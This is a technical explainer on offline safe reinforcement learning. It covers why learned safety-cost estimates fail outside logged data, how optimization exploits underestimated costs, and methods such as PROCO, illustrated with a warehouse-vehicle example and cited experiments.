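# Learned safety costs outside the logged data: how to check and bound them

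## What is a learned safety cost, and what does it mean to leave the logged data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the consequences of actions. At each step, the program observes a state, such as a robot's position and speed, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, which measures harm such as a collision or a breach of a speed limit. The aim is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping its expected safety cost within a set limit. When nobody can specify the safety cost of every action in every state in advance, engineers train a model on data to estimate it, and this estimate is called a learned safety cost.

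Programs of this kind usually learn by trial and error. Jiang and Xie (2025) note in their survey of the theory, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, that such experiments can have serious consequences when patients or customers are part of the environment. Offline reinforcement learning therefore uses only logged data, a fixed record of states, actions and outcomes, but this means the learner cannot check a guess by trying it. If a model underestimates the cost of an action that never appears in the log, nothing in training corrects the mistake.

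### The constrained problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Write r(s, a) for the reward of action a in state s, c(s, a) for its cost, π for the policy and b for the budget. The task is to

maximize R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b.

Here E is the average over everything that may happen under π, the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Because the constraint limits an average, a policy can satisfy it and still cause an occasional accident. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint, while a hard constraint rules out any violation at any step.

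How often a policy visits each pair of state and action is its occupancy:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The occupancies of all pairs add up to 1. Multiplying each occupancy by the cost of its pair and summing gives the average cost per decision, (1 − γ) C(π) = Σ d(s, a) c(s, a). *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) bases its method on this identity, though it writes constraints as returns that must stay above a threshold, which is equivalent with the sign reversed. The identity separates how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there from the cost of doing so, which a single cost figure combines.

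Offline work involves two policies. The behavior policy, β(a | s), chose the actions in the log. It may be a group of human drivers or an older version of the software. The learner often does not know β and has to estimate it by dividing the number of times action a follows state s by the number of times s occurs. The target policy, π(a | s), is the new one whose safety is in question. The support of the log is the set of pairs with μ(s, a) > 0, where μ(s, a) is the probability that a logged record contains state s and action a. The support depends on the process that generated the log, so a pair in the support can be missing from a short log by chance.

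Overlap is the condition that β(a | s) > 0 whenever π(a | s) > 0. This means that the behavior policy β has some probability of taking any action that the target policy π might take in the same state. Statisticians who study cause and effect also call this condition positivity, and reinforcement learning researchers sometimes call it coverage, as *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) notes.

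Overlap matters because it makes off-policy evaluation possible, that is, estimating the reward or cost of a target policy from data that another policy produced. One simple estimator of the cost per decision reweights the logged costs:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(sᵢ, aᵢ) cᵢ, with w(s, a) = d(s, a) / μ(s, a).

The weight w is the density ratio, which is how often the target policy would visit a pair divided by how often the log does. A record therefore counts for more when the target policy would visit its pair more often than the log does. Theorists call the largest ratio over all pairs the concentrability and use it as a worst-case measure of poor coverage. The ratio is infinite for any pair that the target policy visits outside the support.

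### A warehouse vehicle

In an invented example, a vehicle carries goods around a warehouse, and at each decision it goes either slow or fast. It makes 80% of its decisions on open floor at least 3 m wide and 20% in aisles 2 m wide. The log comes from human drivers, who went fast in 30% of their open-floor decisions and never in the aisles. The safety cost is 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise, so c(s, a) is the probability of a near miss. The budget is 0.05 per decision. The target policy always drives fast. Speed does not affect where the next job sends the vehicle, so the split between floor and aisle is the same for every policy.

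| Situation and speed | Share of logged decisions | Share under the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor, slow | 56% | 0% |
| Open floor, fast | 24% | 80% |
| Aisle, slow | 20% | 0% |
| Aisle, fast | 0% | 20% |

The target policy's true cost per decision is 0.8 × c(open, fast) + 0.2 × c(aisle, fast). Each record of fast driving on the open floor gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.24, or about 3.3, and the reweighted records give a sound estimate of the first term. The log has no records of fast driving in the aisles, so the estimator omits the second term. Even as the log grows, the estimate converges to 0.8 × c(open, fast), which amounts to assuming that fast driving in a narrow aisle never causes a near miss.

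In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) write the value of any target policy as a sum of this kind, with one part from the region where overlap holds and another from the region where it fails. The log determines only the first part. We could fit a model to the open-floor records to predict the aisles, but Khan and colleagues describe the premise that a model extrapolates accurately beyond the support as "strong and unverifiable". Relying on this premise generally gives biased estimates, although it is reasonable when the model's form is known to be right.

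### Known, logged and inferred costs

"Learned cost" refers to either a cost model or a cost critic. A cost model estimates the immediate cost c(s, a). A cost critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected total future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A perfect cost model does not guarantee a good critic, and how much can go wrong depends on what the engineers started with.

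Sometimes they have the cost function itself and only need to estimate its long-run sum. Ko and colleagues work in this setting: the learner is given the reward and constraint signals for every pair, and the log consists of triples (state, action, next state). In the warehouse, this would be like having a rule that assigns a fixed penalty to every fast decision in an aisle. The immediate cost is then free of error everywhere, including outside the support, but the transition probabilities are still unknown. If speed did affect what happens next, contrary to the simplification above, a vehicle that took an aisle fast might overshoot into a crossing, and the log would contain no triples showing how often. The critic's estimate of long-run cost can therefore be badly wrong for a pair even when the immediate cost is exactly right.

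More often in published research, the log contains a cost for every step but no formula behind it. The standard example is the benchmark suite released with *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). It contains over 75,000 recorded runs, or trajectories, from 38 simulated tasks ranging from robot control to driving, and each dataset records costs alongside the usual rewards. With such data, the immediate cost of a logged pair can be estimated with ordinary statistics, and more records reduce the error from noise. For a pair outside the support, the learner has to predict both the immediate cost and how the world will respond.

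The training of a critic mixes the two regions. Xu and colleagues write the standard update as

Q(s, a) ← c + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π in state s′.

The cost c and the next state s′ come from the log, but the target policy supplies the next action a′. Suppose that a logged vehicle leaves the open floor for an aisle without incident, and that γ is 0.9. The true future cost of entering that aisle fast is 0.5, but the critic has no training data for that action and happens to estimate 0.02. The update then assigns the logged open-floor decision a value of 0 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, when the correct value is 0.45. The critic now underestimates the cost of an action drivers took every day because it was wrong about one that no driver took. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same backward spread for reward critics, where it is worse because the update picks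 the action with the highest estimate. Optimizing a policy against a cost critic has a similar effect. In online learning, new experience would correct the error, but as Xu and colleagues stress, offline learning cannot collect any.

The third situation is one in which the cost function is itself the unknown, and people's judgments have to stand in for it. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, argue that this is where the practical difficulty lies, since benchmarks supply the cost function and real applications first have to write one down. Researchers have tried several kinds of evidence:

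- Labels. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, use a yes-or-no safety label on each short segment of behavior.
- Comparisons. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, infer both the cost function and the threshold from judgments about which of two trajectories is better, together with safety labels.
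- Rejected examples. *OSIL* (2026) trains a cost model to estimate how likely a state and action are to belong to behavior that people did not prefer, and then trains a cost critic on that model's output.
- Demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) looks for a cost function under which the best policy within a given budget would produce the same trajectories as the expert.

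An inferred cost can be wrong even for a pair that makes up half the log. Li and colleagues identify one such error, in the scale of the costs. The common Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a rater prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 at σ(C₂ − C₁), where C₁ and C₂ are the estimated total costs and σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. Training rewards ranking the trajectories correctly, but a budget applies to the average cost, which depends on magnitudes. If three trajectories truly cost 0, 1 and 20, their mean is 7. A model that scores them 0, 1 and 2 ranks them perfectly but gives a mean of 1. Li and colleagues argue that real costs tend to have long tails like this, because one collision leaves a robot in a position where another is more likely, and that Bradley–Terry models therefore underestimate the expected cost.

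In theory, scale can be recovered from noisy comparisons, because raters disagree more often when two options are close. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The proof needs unlimited data and raters whose mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly, which human raters' mistakes are unlikely to do. Comparisons without noise reveal only the order of the options.

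A learned cost may also attach danger to the wrong moment, even if it ranks segments well. Haroon and Fleming train a value for each state from comparisons of whole segments, so training constrains only the difference between the two segments' summed values. Individual values can change without affecting the fit to the comparisons, as long as that difference stays the same in every pair.

Demonstrations are also ambiguous, and in the warehouse the ambiguity is about fast driving in the aisles, which the log doesn't contain. If the drivers were experts who went as fast as safety allowed, their slowness there is evidence that higher speeds have a safety cost. It isn't evidence of that if they slowed down to read the shelves, and the log would look the same in both cases. Gong and colleagues add that errors in learned costs accumulate over long tasks, so they skip the cost model and train the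 policy directly on the labels.

### What held-out accuracy measures

The usual check on a trained model is to set aside part of the data, train on the rest and count the errors on the part set aside. Jiang and Xie explain why this works well in ordinary prediction. For a fixed model and n held-out records, the measured error rate differs from the true one by at most √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ), with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. But the true error rate here is the rate on further cases drawn the same way as the log. In the warehouse, those cases are further decisions by the same drivers, none of which involves driving fast in an aisle.

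A critic's Bellman error on a pair is the gap between its value for that pair and the value that an exact version of the update above would give. Jiang and Xie show that the error in the target policy's estimated value equals 1/(1 − γ) times the critic's average Bellman error over that policy's own occupancy. This average matters for safety, rather than the average over the log, because a critic with no error on the log can still have errors of any size on pairs that only the target policy visits.

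Suppose two cost functions both give the correct near-miss rate for the three kinds of decision in the log, and for fast driving in an aisle, one gives 0 and the other gives 1. Their predictions are identical for every held-out record, so no accuracy score can distinguish them, and a log a thousand times longer would not help. But their estimates of the target policy's cost differ by 0.2, which is four times the whole budget. Skalse and colleagues use the term "mask" for this kind of freedom, where two reward functions (or costs, with the sign reversed) agree everywhere except on a chosen set of transitions. They also conclude that no guarantee is possible when a reward is learned in one environment and used in another where the reachable states differ greatly. The result then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning how it tends to generalize where there are no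 data.

A model that predicts very accurately on the open floor may well have learned something about braking distances that also applies in aisles. But inferring this from its accuracy assumes that the same regularities hold in both places, and held-out records from the open floor cannot test that assumption.

Experiments with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, show a milder form of the problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a public benchmark may mislead when the answers scored during training differ substantially from the benchmark's. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports this warning. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 predicted which reward model would train the better language model much less well than accuracy on prompts from the training set did, and its correlation with the trained model's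 performance was even negative. Both experiments concern rewards and a shift in the prompts, and neither isolates actions that are missing from the data altogether.

Haroon and Fleming studied something closer to safety costs. On nine simulated robot tasks, they used a learned safety value to reweight individual logged steps, then fitted a policy to the result. Held-out accuracy did not predict how the policy would perform. However, the reweighting was partly responsible, because replacing the learned value with the exact costs did not improve the results.

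## Why does optimizing a policy lead it to where the cost estimate is too low?

The warehouse log doesn't determine the cost of driving fast in the aisles, so a model's estimate of it may be too high or too low. If engineers picked a policy without looking at the estimates, it would include actions with errors in both directions. An optimizer compares many actions and keeps the ones that look best, and an action's estimated cost can be low either because its true cost is low or because the estimate is wrong.

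### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose that a state offers n actions with true costs c₁ to cₙ, and that a model gives the estimates ĉᵢ = cᵢ + eᵢ, where every error eᵢ averages zero. Then

E[ min ĉᵢ ] ≤ min cᵢ.

Suppose each action's cost estimate is unbiased and action j has the lowest true cost, cⱼ. The lowest estimate is never above j's estimate, ĉⱼ, which averages cⱼ, so the lowest estimate averages at most cⱼ. The chosen action is the one with the lowest estimate, and its true cost is at least cⱼ, so its estimate is, on average, at or below its true cost. This bias comes entirely from choosing by the estimates. Decision analysts call the effect the optimizer's curse, and Ben-Haim (2019) proves it in this form, for values to be maximized, in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

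Suppose the warehouse vehicle can drive through an aisle in ten ways, each with a true near-miss probability of 0.10, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimate averages 0.10 − 1.54 × 0.05 = 0.023. That is less than half of a budget of 0.05, but the true probability is twice the budget for all ten ways.

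A constrained optimizer only has to find an action whose estimated cost is within the budget, even if that estimate isn't the lowest. The table shows how often such an action exists when every action's true cost is 0.10.

| Actions compared | Standard deviation of the errors | Average lowest estimate | Chance that at least one estimate fits the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.072 | 29% |
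| 10 | 0.05 | 0.023 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.085 | about 3 in a million |

The last row describes actions that the log covers well. An average over n records has a standard deviation of about 0.3/√n here, so 900 records of an action reduce the error in its cost estimate to about 0.01.

Now suppose five of the ten ways have errors of 0.01 because drivers used them often, and the other five have errors of 0.05 because the log contains none of them. All ten still have a true cost of 0.10. One of the five uncovered ways then has the lowest estimate about 92% of the time, because larger errors produce more extreme estimates and the optimizer picks the lowest. Even if the uncovered ways have a true cost of 0.15, one of them has the lowest estimate about 44% of the time.

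The assumption that errors average zero is optimistic for actions outside the support. A model that treats a narrow aisle like open floor would underestimate the cost of all ten ways, and selection would add to that bias. A policy can exploit errors in a reweighted estimate, or in a model's scores for written answers, in the same way it exploits errors in a cost critic.

### How the reward and the budget add to the pull

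The reward estimate has errors too. The same argument applies with the sign reversed, so the action with the highest estimated reward tends to be one whose reward is overestimated. The search therefore favors pairs whose reward estimate is too high and whose cost estimate is too low. Both errors tend to be largest where the log has no records.

Maximizing reward can also lead a policy to untried actions even when the reward estimate is correct. Fast driving in the aisles would move more goods, and the drivers may have avoided it because it was dangerous. The budget can restrain speed on the open floor because the log records how often fast driving there leads to a near miss, but in the aisles the restraint depends entirely on the model's guess at that rate.

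Many algorithms handle the budget b with a Lagrange multiplier, a nonnegative penalty weight λ. They maximize R(π) − λ(Ĉ(π) − b) over policies π, where Ĉ is the estimated cost. They raise λ when Ĉ is over the budget and lower it when Ĉ is under. In the ten-action example, λ falls because the estimate of 0.023 is 0.027 under the budget, but it should rise because the true cost is 0.05 over. The lower λ gives reward more weight in the next update, which moves the policy further in the wrong direction.

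Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that cost estimates need to be more accurate than reward estimates. A reward estimate can be far off and still improve the policy if it ranks the actions correctly. But the update of λ compares the cost estimate with a fixed budget, so even a small error can push λ the wrong way when the cost is near the budget.

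### How one low estimate lowers others

The critic's update passes a low estimate back to the pairs that lead to it. This is called bootstrapping, since the critic learns from its own estimates. Wu and colleagues point out that bootstrapping can build up the bias from selection, because the low estimate may itself result from selection, and the same selection happens again one step earlier.

A chain of such steps shows how much this adds. Let each of the ten actions cost 0.10 and lead to the same next state, which again offers ten actions of the same kind, and so on forever. With γ = 0.9, the true future cost of any action is 0.10 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. Suppose that training adds an independent error with standard deviation 0.05 to each action's value, and that the update uses the next action with the lowest estimate. The average lowest estimate V then satisfies

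V = 0.10 + 0.9 V − 0.077,

which gives V = 0.23. A budget of 0.05 per decision corresponds to 0.5 on this scale. The critic's value is therefore well under the budget for a policy that costs twice the budget. Errors that nobody had selected would partly cancel along the chain. The selected ones are nearly all negative, so they add up.

Some algorithms take this minimum explicitly. Others train a separate policy to choose the next action, and the same bias arises more gradually. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, point out that these algorithms adjust the policy to reduce its estimated cost whenever that estimate exceeds the limit. Each adjustment moves the policy toward actions with low estimated costs, including actions whose costs are underestimated.

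With logged data, a minimum over all possible actions includes actions that the log does not contain. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) identifies this as a source of underestimated hazard in offline training. The number of improvement rounds also matters. An algorithm can estimate the cost of one fixed policy and improve on it once, or feed each improvement back into the next estimate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, note that the second approach can combine good parts of different logged runs but also accumulates bias from unfamiliar actions.

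### Action drift and state drift

A policy can leave the log through its actions or through the states it reaches. Let d(s) be the target policy's occupancy of state s, summed over all actions, and let μ(s) be the share of logged records in that state. The density ratio is then a product of two factors:

w(s, a) = [ d(s) / μ(s) ] × [ π(a | s) / β(a | s) ].

Action drift makes the second factor large because the policy, in a familiar state, takes an action that the drivers rarely or never took there. State drift makes the first factor large because the policy reaches states that the drivers rarely or never visited.

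State drift can build up from actions that look harmless one at a time. Suppose the drivers' steering moves the vehicle 1 cm left or right at each decision, with equal probability, while the target policy always goes left. After one decision, the vehicle is in a position that appears many times in the log. After fifty, it is half a meter off its original line in an aisle 2 m wide. A driver would go left fifty times in a row about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Each steering choice, and even the final position, is in the support, but no log of realistic size contains that position. The critic's estimate there is a guess, and the log has no example of how to steer back.

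A bound from Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, gives an idea of how fast such changes can compound. It limits the true cost of a policy that stays close to the behavior policy in every state:

C(π) ≤ C(β) + (c_max + γA) √(2κ) / (1 − γ)².

Here κ is an upper limit on how much the two policies differ, measured by KL divergence, and c_max is the largest immediate cost. A is the average extra cost, in the worst state, of taking the behavior policy's action once instead of the new policy's. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up costs over time, and the other from the growing difference between the states the two policies visit.

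If c_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0, the total cost can never exceed 10. With κ = 0.0001, the bound allows the new policy to cost 1.4 more than the old one. With κ = 0.01, which is still a small change in each decision, it allows 14 more, which is above the maximum total cost, so the bound is uninformative. This is a worst case, and real policies may drift much less, but keeping each decision close to the old policy's offers weak protection over a long run.

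Many remedies deal only with actions. In *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where OOD stands for "out of distribution", Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026) make this criticism of several well-known methods that discourage unfamiliar actions. These methods can prevent the first departure from the log, but they offer little help once chance has put the agent in an unfamiliar state. A rule that allows only logged actions gives no guidance in a state with no logged actions. It can even do harm in a familiar state if every logged action there is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues let their policy try an unlogged action in that case, because it may be safe.

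Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) found in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that leaving out state drift also makes the estimate of a policy's cost unreliable. DICE methods learn the weights w from the log. Some recent variants use a simplified training step to be more stable, and Kim and colleagues proved that one basic version of this step yields only the action factor.

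They then tested the consequences in purely offline training on three simulated walking and running robots. For each trained policy, they compared the reward estimated from the log with the average reward in actual runs:

| Task | Typical error, action factor only | Typical error, both factors |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90.62 | 20.70 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.58 | 26.44 |
| Walker2d | 111.63 | 9.20 |

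The errors are root mean squares, so they don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. They are also errors in estimated reward, but a cost estimate multiplies the logged costs by the same weights. Kim and colleagues report that a constrained algorithm with only the action factor completely failed to stay within its cost limit. Their algorithm estimates both factors, and its average true cost stayed under the limit in all 38 tasks of the benchmark suite described earlier.

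### Estimated and true cost side by side

Two experiments measured the gap in cost directly, although in both the learner could collect new data. Wu and colleagues trained SAC-Lag, an algorithm that uses a Lagrange multiplier and reuses data from earlier versions of its policy, on two simulated tasks. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and compared the average with the critic's estimate. They describe the underestimation as severe, and the policies also did poorly at keeping to the cost limit.

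They then repeated the training with an approximate upper bound on the true cost, calculated as the average of several critics' estimates plus two standard deviations. They also tested their full algorithm without its safety margin. Violations rose considerably, and the final policy still exceeded the limit on two tasks. This suggests that the low estimates helped cause the violations.

Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison for two other algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, using 1,000 episodes for each true value. The estimates were consistently and significantly below the true cost in various environments. Both algorithms train on runs of the current policy, so old data is evidently not the only cause of the bias. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still name errors in estimated cumulative cost as one of two causes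 of violations when a learner reuses old data.

Online learning can nevertheless correct an underestimate. The policy takes the action because its estimated cost is low, the true cost enters the data, and the next estimate is higher. But collecting that data exposes the vehicle to near misses. In the ten-action example, an average over 36 trials has an error of about 0.05. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 900 trials, in which the vehicle would have about 90 near misses. Overestimates can last longer, because the policy avoids the action and gathers no data to correct them. Gao and colleagues still found a gap during training, probably because the policy keeps changing and each change leads it to new errors before the data can correct the earlier ones.

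In offline learning, the policy also moves toward the underestimated action, but the log doesn't change, so further training fits the policy more closely to the mistaken estimate. Gao and colleagues propose raising the estimated cost near states that have proved unsafe. They set the size of the increase by comparing the critic's estimates with the costs of fresh runs. With this correction, the gap approached zero. An offline learner can store unsafe states from the log, but it can't set the increase this way because it has no fresh runs.

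Adding the same amount to every cost estimate works less well than a targeted increase. When Gao and colleagues replaced their targeted increase with a constant, the policies earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3.

### When the effect is weak

The bias grows with the number of options the optimizer can choose from. If engineers use the log only to compare two cautious speed settings, the lower cost estimate is too low by 0.56 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.54 for the lowest of ten. A rich policy class, such as a large neural network that can choose a different action in every state, gives the optimizer far more underestimated costs to exploit.

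The effect also fades when the true costs are far apart compared with the errors. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give corrected figures for three options. The bias is 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal. It falls to 0.54 when neighboring values differ by one standard deviation and to 0.07 when they differ by three. In the last case, the option with the best estimate is truly the best 98% of the time. More accurate models help for the same reason, if they are accurate for the actions being compared, not just those in the log.

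Shared errors also weaken the effect of selection. Suppose two actions are equally costly, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the lower estimate is too low 75% of the time. If the errors always agree, this falls to 50%, and the average bias disappears. A neural network probably makes similar errors for similar actions, so choosing among ten slightly different ways through an aisle may introduce much less bias than choosing among ten actions with independent errors. But if the shared error is negative, all ten ways still look too safe.

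Finally, the reward may favor the same actions as safety. If every near miss triggers an automatic two-minute stop, driving slowly in the aisles might deliver more goods as well as being safer. Maximizing reward would then do little to push the policy toward its cost budget, and underestimating the cost would do little damage. Guo and colleagues check for this agreement during training by measuring the angle between the policy change that most improves reward and the one that most improves safety. If the angle is below 90 degrees, the two changes don't conflict, and the algorithm averages them.

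*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reports an offline experiment in which worse cost critics led to only slightly more violations. The researchers made the critics worse by stopping their training after 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps. But stopping early also makes a critic less accurate on the logged data, so the test does not isolate errors outside that data, where even the fully trained critic had no records to learn from.

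## What can a log with few or no accidents teach about cost?

Recorded accidents are the best evidence for correcting a cost estimate that is too low, but a careful operator has very few of them. If the warehouse drivers have a near miss once in every 10,000 decisions, a log of 10,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing none. Operators also step in during data collection to prevent accidents, which keeps out of the log the examples that would most improve a cost model.

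### Why a cost of zero everywhere fits

Suppose every logged cost is 0. Engineers usually train a cost model ĉ to minimize its average squared error,

(1/n) Σ ( ĉ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − cᵢ )².

If every logged cost is 0, a function that is 0 everywhere has no error on the training records or on held-out records. The cost critic Q(s, a) = 0 also satisfies the critic's update exactly for any policy. An algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier λ then estimates every policy's cost at 0, which is within any positive budget. It therefore lowers λ to 0 and maximizes reward alone.

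The opposite function fits just as well. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) use one set of safe demonstrations and another that is faster but possibly unsafe. Their rule amounts to a cost of zero for every pair in the support of the safe demonstrations and a positive cost for every other pair. They look for the policy that comes closest to the fast demonstrations without leaving the safe support, and they prove that a policy that exactly meets this condition avoids the unsafe region with high probability. However, the policy can only do what the safe demonstrators also did. In the warehouse, it could not drive fast in a 2 m aisle, but it also could not use a 6 m corridor that opened after the drivers produced the log.

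Many other cost functions lie between these two and fit a safe log equally well, which is why Seo and colleagues call the recovery of a cost function from demonstrations ill-posed. To choose among them, engineers must add a written rule, a belief about how experts behave, labels from people, or an assumption such as smoothness. Any claim about the cost of a state the log doesn't cover then depends on that addition, not on the log. Zero cost everywhere is also an assumption, and a network trained only on zeros tends to predict it by default.

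### Safe now, but too late to avoid an accident

A logged cost of 0 can be misleading even for a state in the log. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that people stop whenever it is about to hit an obstacle during data collection. The last recorded state is safe, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if nobody had stopped it.

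Suppose the warehouse vehicle travels at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs v²/2a = 2 m to stop. If it is 1.5 m from a shelf, in an aisle too narrow for a turn, no action the vehicle takes can prevent a collision. A supervisor with an external brake can still stop it, and the log then shows a cost of 0.

To define such states, let h(s) be positive if state s violates the safety constraint, and zero or negative otherwise. The feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy keeps h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at all later steps. A state outside this set may not violate anything yet, but it is doomed, because a violation will follow whatever the policy does. The feasibility value expresses this as a number:

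V(s) = min over policies of [ max over t of h(sₜ) ].

A positive value means that even the best policy violates the constraint at some point. In a log without violations, h is never positive, so a value learned from it is never positive either, and every state appears feasible. This undermines algorithms that train a policy to stay inside the feasible set.

Safe demonstrations are ambiguous in a related way, as Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. Avoiding failure requires avoiding every doomed state, since entering one leads to failure. Avoiding every doomed state also prevents failure, because the doomed states include the failure states. Experts with either goal therefore behave identically, and no number of safe demonstrations can reveal which set of states they meant to avoid. The paper shows that an idealized form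 of inverse constraint learning, which infers constraints from demonstrations, recovers the whole doomed set.

That set depends on how the system moves. If a heavy load halves the vehicle's braking to 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 m to stop from 2 m/s. A constraint learned from unloaded vehicles would permit 2 m/s when 3 m from a shelf, where a loaded vehicle can no longer avoid a collision.

The proof also assumes that nobody rescues the expert. If supervisors intervene, doomed states appear in the demonstrations, and a method that permits every demonstrated state will permit them too. The support rule in *DexDICE* would have this problem if its safe demonstrations included rescues.

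### A written rule and simulated violations

Xue and colleagues supply the missing information in words. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot pushes a box among hazards and pillars, and it is unsafe if it is within 0.3 m of a hazard or touching a pillar. Their method, PROCO, gives a language model this rule and a description of the robot's sensor readings. The language model, which is instructed to err on the side of caution, then writes a short program that returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one.

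PROCO then tests the program on real data. The program must flag all the unsafe transitions that the engineers have set aside (at most 100) and between 10% and 30% of the safe records. If it fails, the language model receives the result and revises the program, with a limit of ten queries. In the box task, the first program flagged only 2% of the safe records. The second widened the margins to 0.60 m from hazards and 0.75 m from pillars and flagged 40%, so the third reduced them to 0.45 m and 0.60 m.

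For a walking robot with a speed limit, the first program set its threshold 5% below the limit but still missed 2 of the 100 unsafe transitions. The written rule was correct, but the program could not compute it from the robot's observations, which include only its speed at the end of each step. The robot may have gone faster during the step. The third version used a margin of 15%.

If a program flags 100 out of 100 randomly chosen violations in this test, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of such violations. That figure is too optimistic if the same 100 cases have already guided revisions, and it doesn't cover kinds of accident missing from the sample. For example, without the clause about pillars, and with no pillar collision among the 100 cases, the same log could yield a cost of 0 right beside a pillar. The engineers also chose the requirement to flag 10% to 30% of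 safe records, and the true share of dangerous states could be higher or lower.

The second part of PROCO is a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action. PROCO trains seven neural networks on the log and keeps the best five. Starting from logged states, it simulates the current policy's actions with some random noise and treats a predicted state as unsafe if the program flags any of the five predictions. It trains the feasibility value on these simulated violations and the relabeled log. An existing offline algorithm then uses that value to train the policy on the logged actions.

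The main theoretical result assumes that the five networks are calibrated, meaning that their predictions include the true dynamics for every state and action. It also assumes that every doomed state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps. Under these assumptions, the learned value is positive for every action in a doomed state if γ is close enough to 1. But calibration must also hold for pairs outside the support, where the log has no records to check the predictions against.

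Xue and colleagues accept that such accuracy is rare and prove a weaker bound for a doomed state s:

Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − γᵗ) h_min + γᵗ E[ h(sₜ) ] − γᵗ t K δ.

Here t is the number of steps to the point where the expected violation is greatest, and h_min is the value of h in safe states. δ is the model's largest one-step error, and K limits how much an error in the predicted states can change the expected value of h. The paper defines δ through KL divergence, but the argument holds only if δ is measured in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

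For example, let h be −1 in safe states and 1 in violations, so K = 2, and let γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. If a violation is certain after t steps, the bound is 0.88 for t = 1, 0.43 for t = 5 and −0.10 for t = 10. A negative bound no longer guarantees that the doomed state gets a positive value. The cautious program therefore also flags states close to an accident, so that the simulation takes fewer steps to get from a doomed state to a flagged one.

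The experiments cover 17 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots. Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe records from the training data except the 100 transitions per task used to check the program. They then ran three existing algorithms with and without PROCO, along with a policy that copies the logged actions. A scaled cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

| Method | Safe tasks out of 17 | Average cost | Average reward |
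|---|---|---|---|
| Copying logged actions | 0 | 4.44 | 0.36 |
| FISOR | 0 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 1.44 | 0.19 |

The first row shows that a policy can copy only safe records and still be unsafe on every task. PROCO greatly reduces the cost of all three algorithms, but it also cuts FISOR's reward by almost three quarters. A few recorded accidents are a poor substitute for the rule. When Xue and colleagues returned a tenth of the unsafe data to the log, FISOR's average cost without PROCO was still about 6.9.

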